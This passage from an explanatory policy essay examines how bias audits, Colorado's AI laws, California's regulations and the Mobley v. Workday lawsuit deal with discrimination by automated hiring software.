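2. Firms respond with visible structures, such as written policies, grievance procedures and training.
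3. The structures become so common that lawyers and managers regard them as what a law-abiding firm has.
4. Judges begin to accept them as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether they work.

Edelman, Linda Krieger and colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether the judge merely mentioned such structures, treated them as relevant, or deferred to them by inferring from their existence that the firm had not discriminated. Deference became more common over time and was most likely when plaintiffs had little power and when judges had to rule on something about the firm that was hard to observe directly.

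The study can't show how many of those judges reached the wrong result, because nobody knows which employers had discriminated. Some structures do help. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006) that making particular people responsible for diversity led to the broadest increases in women and minorities in management, while diversity training was among the least effective measures. They followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002, using federal workforce reports of the kind the EEOC now wants to abolish. Their results suggest that a judge should ask what a structure has achieved, not just whether it exists.

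A bias audit is the sort of structure Edelman had in mind. It is hard to observe how hiring software works, and a report by an outside auditor looks objective. If judges got used to accepting a ratio of 0.83 as proof of care, an open standard would become a safe harbour that no legislature had voted for. Critics of thresholds can't avoid this problem just by keeping numbers out of the statute.

### Colorado drops its duty of care

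Colorado has tried to write both kinds of law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, a standard with no metric or threshold. It never took effect. The legislature delayed it from February to June 2026. Industry opposition grew until Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

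In May the governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

| | Repealed law (SB 24-205) | Replacement (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Notice, explanation and human review |
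| Regular checks for discrimination | Yearly impact assessment and review, with exceptions for some small firms | None |
| If a firm discovers discrimination | Tell the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report it |
| Legal effect of compliance | Presumption of reasonable care, only against the attorney general | No defence under any other law |

Under the repealed law, the employer with the ratio of 0.83 would have described any metrics it used in its yearly assessment. If it had met all the law's requirements, a court would have presumed that it took reasonable care. The attorney general could have tried to rebut that presumption. A rejected woman could also have brought her own claim under existing discrimination law, where the presumption would not have applied.

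The new law gives her more information about her own case. The employer must tell her beforehand that it uses the program and, within 30 days of rejecting her, explain the program's part in the decision. She can then ask for a review by a trained person who can overturn the decision and doesn't simply defer to the program. A reviewer might well notice that her career break was parental leave. But the employer only has to offer a review as far as it is "commercially reasonable", and an employer with 10,000 applicants could argue that it isn't. Since she sees only her own result, she would never learn that the program passes fewer women.

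Colorado's new law covers more tools than New York's because it applies if a program's output is more than a trivial factor in the outcome. An employer couldn't avoid the law by giving a recruiter's rating as much weight as the program's output. The law also requires courts to divide fault between the vendor and the employer, and it voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination.

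The law differs most from a safe harbour in stating that compliance "does not constitute a defense" to a breach of any other law. An employer can send every notice on time and still lose a discrimination case. This is right for a law about notices, because sending them doesn't show whether the employer discriminated. The law's weakness is enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the firm 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature added $46,190 for this work, based on 0.4 of a full-time post, which would pay for about four investigations a year at 200 hours each.

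### California treats testing as evidence

Under regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, an employer may not use an automated system that discriminates, subject to the usual defences. Evidence that the employer did or didn't test for bias is relevant to both the claim and the defence. A court can consider the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the testing, its results and how the employer responded to them. Employers must also keep the relevant data for four years.

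The employer with the CV program could offer its 0.83 as evidence, but a rejected woman could answer that the gap was statistically significant and that the employer did nothing about it. This employer would still have a stronger defence than one that had never tested, but a weaker defence than one that had found and fixed the career-break problem.

This seems the best option for an ordinary hiring tool. It rewards testing without giving every employer above 0.8 the same protection. It also directs judges to the results and the employer's response, which makes the deference Edelman described less likely. The drawback is that no employer can know in advance how much its testing will count.

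In 2026, California also adopted what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI audits and assessments (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, 2026). Standards for auditors could address a gap, because New York City doesn't license the people who audit hiring tools. But a legislature that makes audits more reliable will face pressure to give them more weight in court. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if a private body had certified their model. Even a competent and honest certifier would have missed some dangers, and the people injured would have borne the losses.

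### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit in California shows what can happen when passing a test gives a vendor no immunity. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, which sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. He says he has applied for over 100 jobs through the software since 2017 and that employers rejected him every time. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports that one rejection came late at night, less than an hour after he applied.

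Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024 the court let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed it part of their hiring. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC had supported him, citing guidance it later deleted.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim against Workday. She reasoned that they all share the question of whether Workday's system puts older applicants at a disadvantage, even if employers give its output different weight. The applicants must prove that the system caused a significant disparity, whether or not it passed an audit.

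Workday tests its software for bias and had publicised this in an "AI Fact Sheet", according to the law firm Houston Harbaugh. The applicants asked for the test data, but on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand it over. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The applicants had argued that Workday gave up the privilege by advertising its testing and by sharing some of the data with an outside auditor. The judge also ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, which belongs to the customers under its contracts, according to CDF Labor Law (2026).

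The privilege is reasonable in that a company that expects its opponents to read every test may run fewer of them. But the ruling also lets a vendor advertise that it tests for bias while keeping the results from the people who say the software harmed them. California's regulations may limit this. Judge Lin kept the California claims in the case in June, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, and a party generally can't rely on privileged evidence while hiding it from the other side. If Workday wanted credit for its testing, it would probably have to disclose it.

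Workday also argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that position, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin allowed the claim anyway, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

The judge must now decide whether the applicants can sue together. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings that Workday made on 10 November. One opposes classes that could include millions of applicants. The other asks the judge to break up the age group of more than 15,000 people because, Workday says, there is "no evidence" that the disputed features ever scored most of them. Workday adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, since the data they obtained don't include it. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has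 yet decided whether the software discriminates.

Workday argues that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful with or without the feature. A better test, which would require applicants' ages, would compare each employer's results before and after it switched the feature on. Suppose an employer advanced 27% of older applicants and 30% of younger ones before, and 21% and 30% afterwards. The ratio of the older group's rate to the younger group's would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.70, and the feature would be an obvious possible cause.

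The lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to check a system. After more than three years, the applicants have established their right to ask whether Workday's software discriminates, but they still lack much of the data they need to find out.

### Checks that can accompany a metric

Regulators can get some of that information sooner by requiring other checks alongside the metric. The evidence for these checks is uneven.

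Outcome sampling, in which an independent reviewer examines a sample of real decisions, has good support. Stanford researchers studied more than four million applications to 150 employers that used one hiring platform, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). They estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the platform had recommended every racial group at the same rate. Equal rates are only a benchmark, so the figure doesn't prove that 40,000 decisions were unlawful, but a regulator can use it to decide where to investigate.

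A regulator would need only about 800 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 40% and 33% in the CV example. It could then ask recruiters who haven't seen the scores to reassess 200 of the rejected applications. At 15 minutes each, this would take 50 hours, a quarter of the time needed for a full investigation.

Complaints cost even less to collect, and they can reveal details that a ratio would not, such as a rejection that arrives in the middle of the night. But New York's experience shows that few people complain about software when they don't know it is judging them. Colorado's notices might help, since they must state that the employer used such software.

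Access for auditors has the best evidence behind it. Upstart's monitor could retrain the company's model and found less discriminatory versions, while Meta's reviewer saw only totals and could check little more than the arithmetic. Access is expensive because the auditor needs skilled staff and the firm has to protect trade secrets and personal data. The repealed Colorado law handled secrecy in a workable way by letting the attorney general demand a firm's impact assessments while exempting them from public-records requests.

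Review dates are useful because both systems and the people they judge change. Amsterdam's welfare model had different biases in its live pilot than in its first test, which supports retesting but doesn't show that once a year is right. An employer with 50,000 applicants could retest every month, while one with 200 may need several years of data. A review after every major software change, which the repealed Colorado law also required, makes more sense than a date alone. The legal threshold needs a review date too, because without one it can last for half a century, as California's 80% threshold has. Colorado's new law requires the attorney general to report each January from 2028 on cases brought and on firms given 60 days to fix violations. The legislature will therefore have two reports before the reporting duty and the 60-day period both expire in 2030.

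A duty to act on known harm would close the largest gap left by passing the test, but it has the least evidence behind it. Colorado repealed its 90-day reporting duty before any firm had to follow it. On its own, such a duty also gives firms a reason not to look for harm, so it has to come with a duty to test. The cost depends on the remedy, and can be low for a developer that already trains many versions of its model. Together, the two duties would require the employer with the ratio of 0.83 to find out why 40 fewer women pass, and then either drop the penalty for career breaks or produce evidence that people who take them do the job less well.
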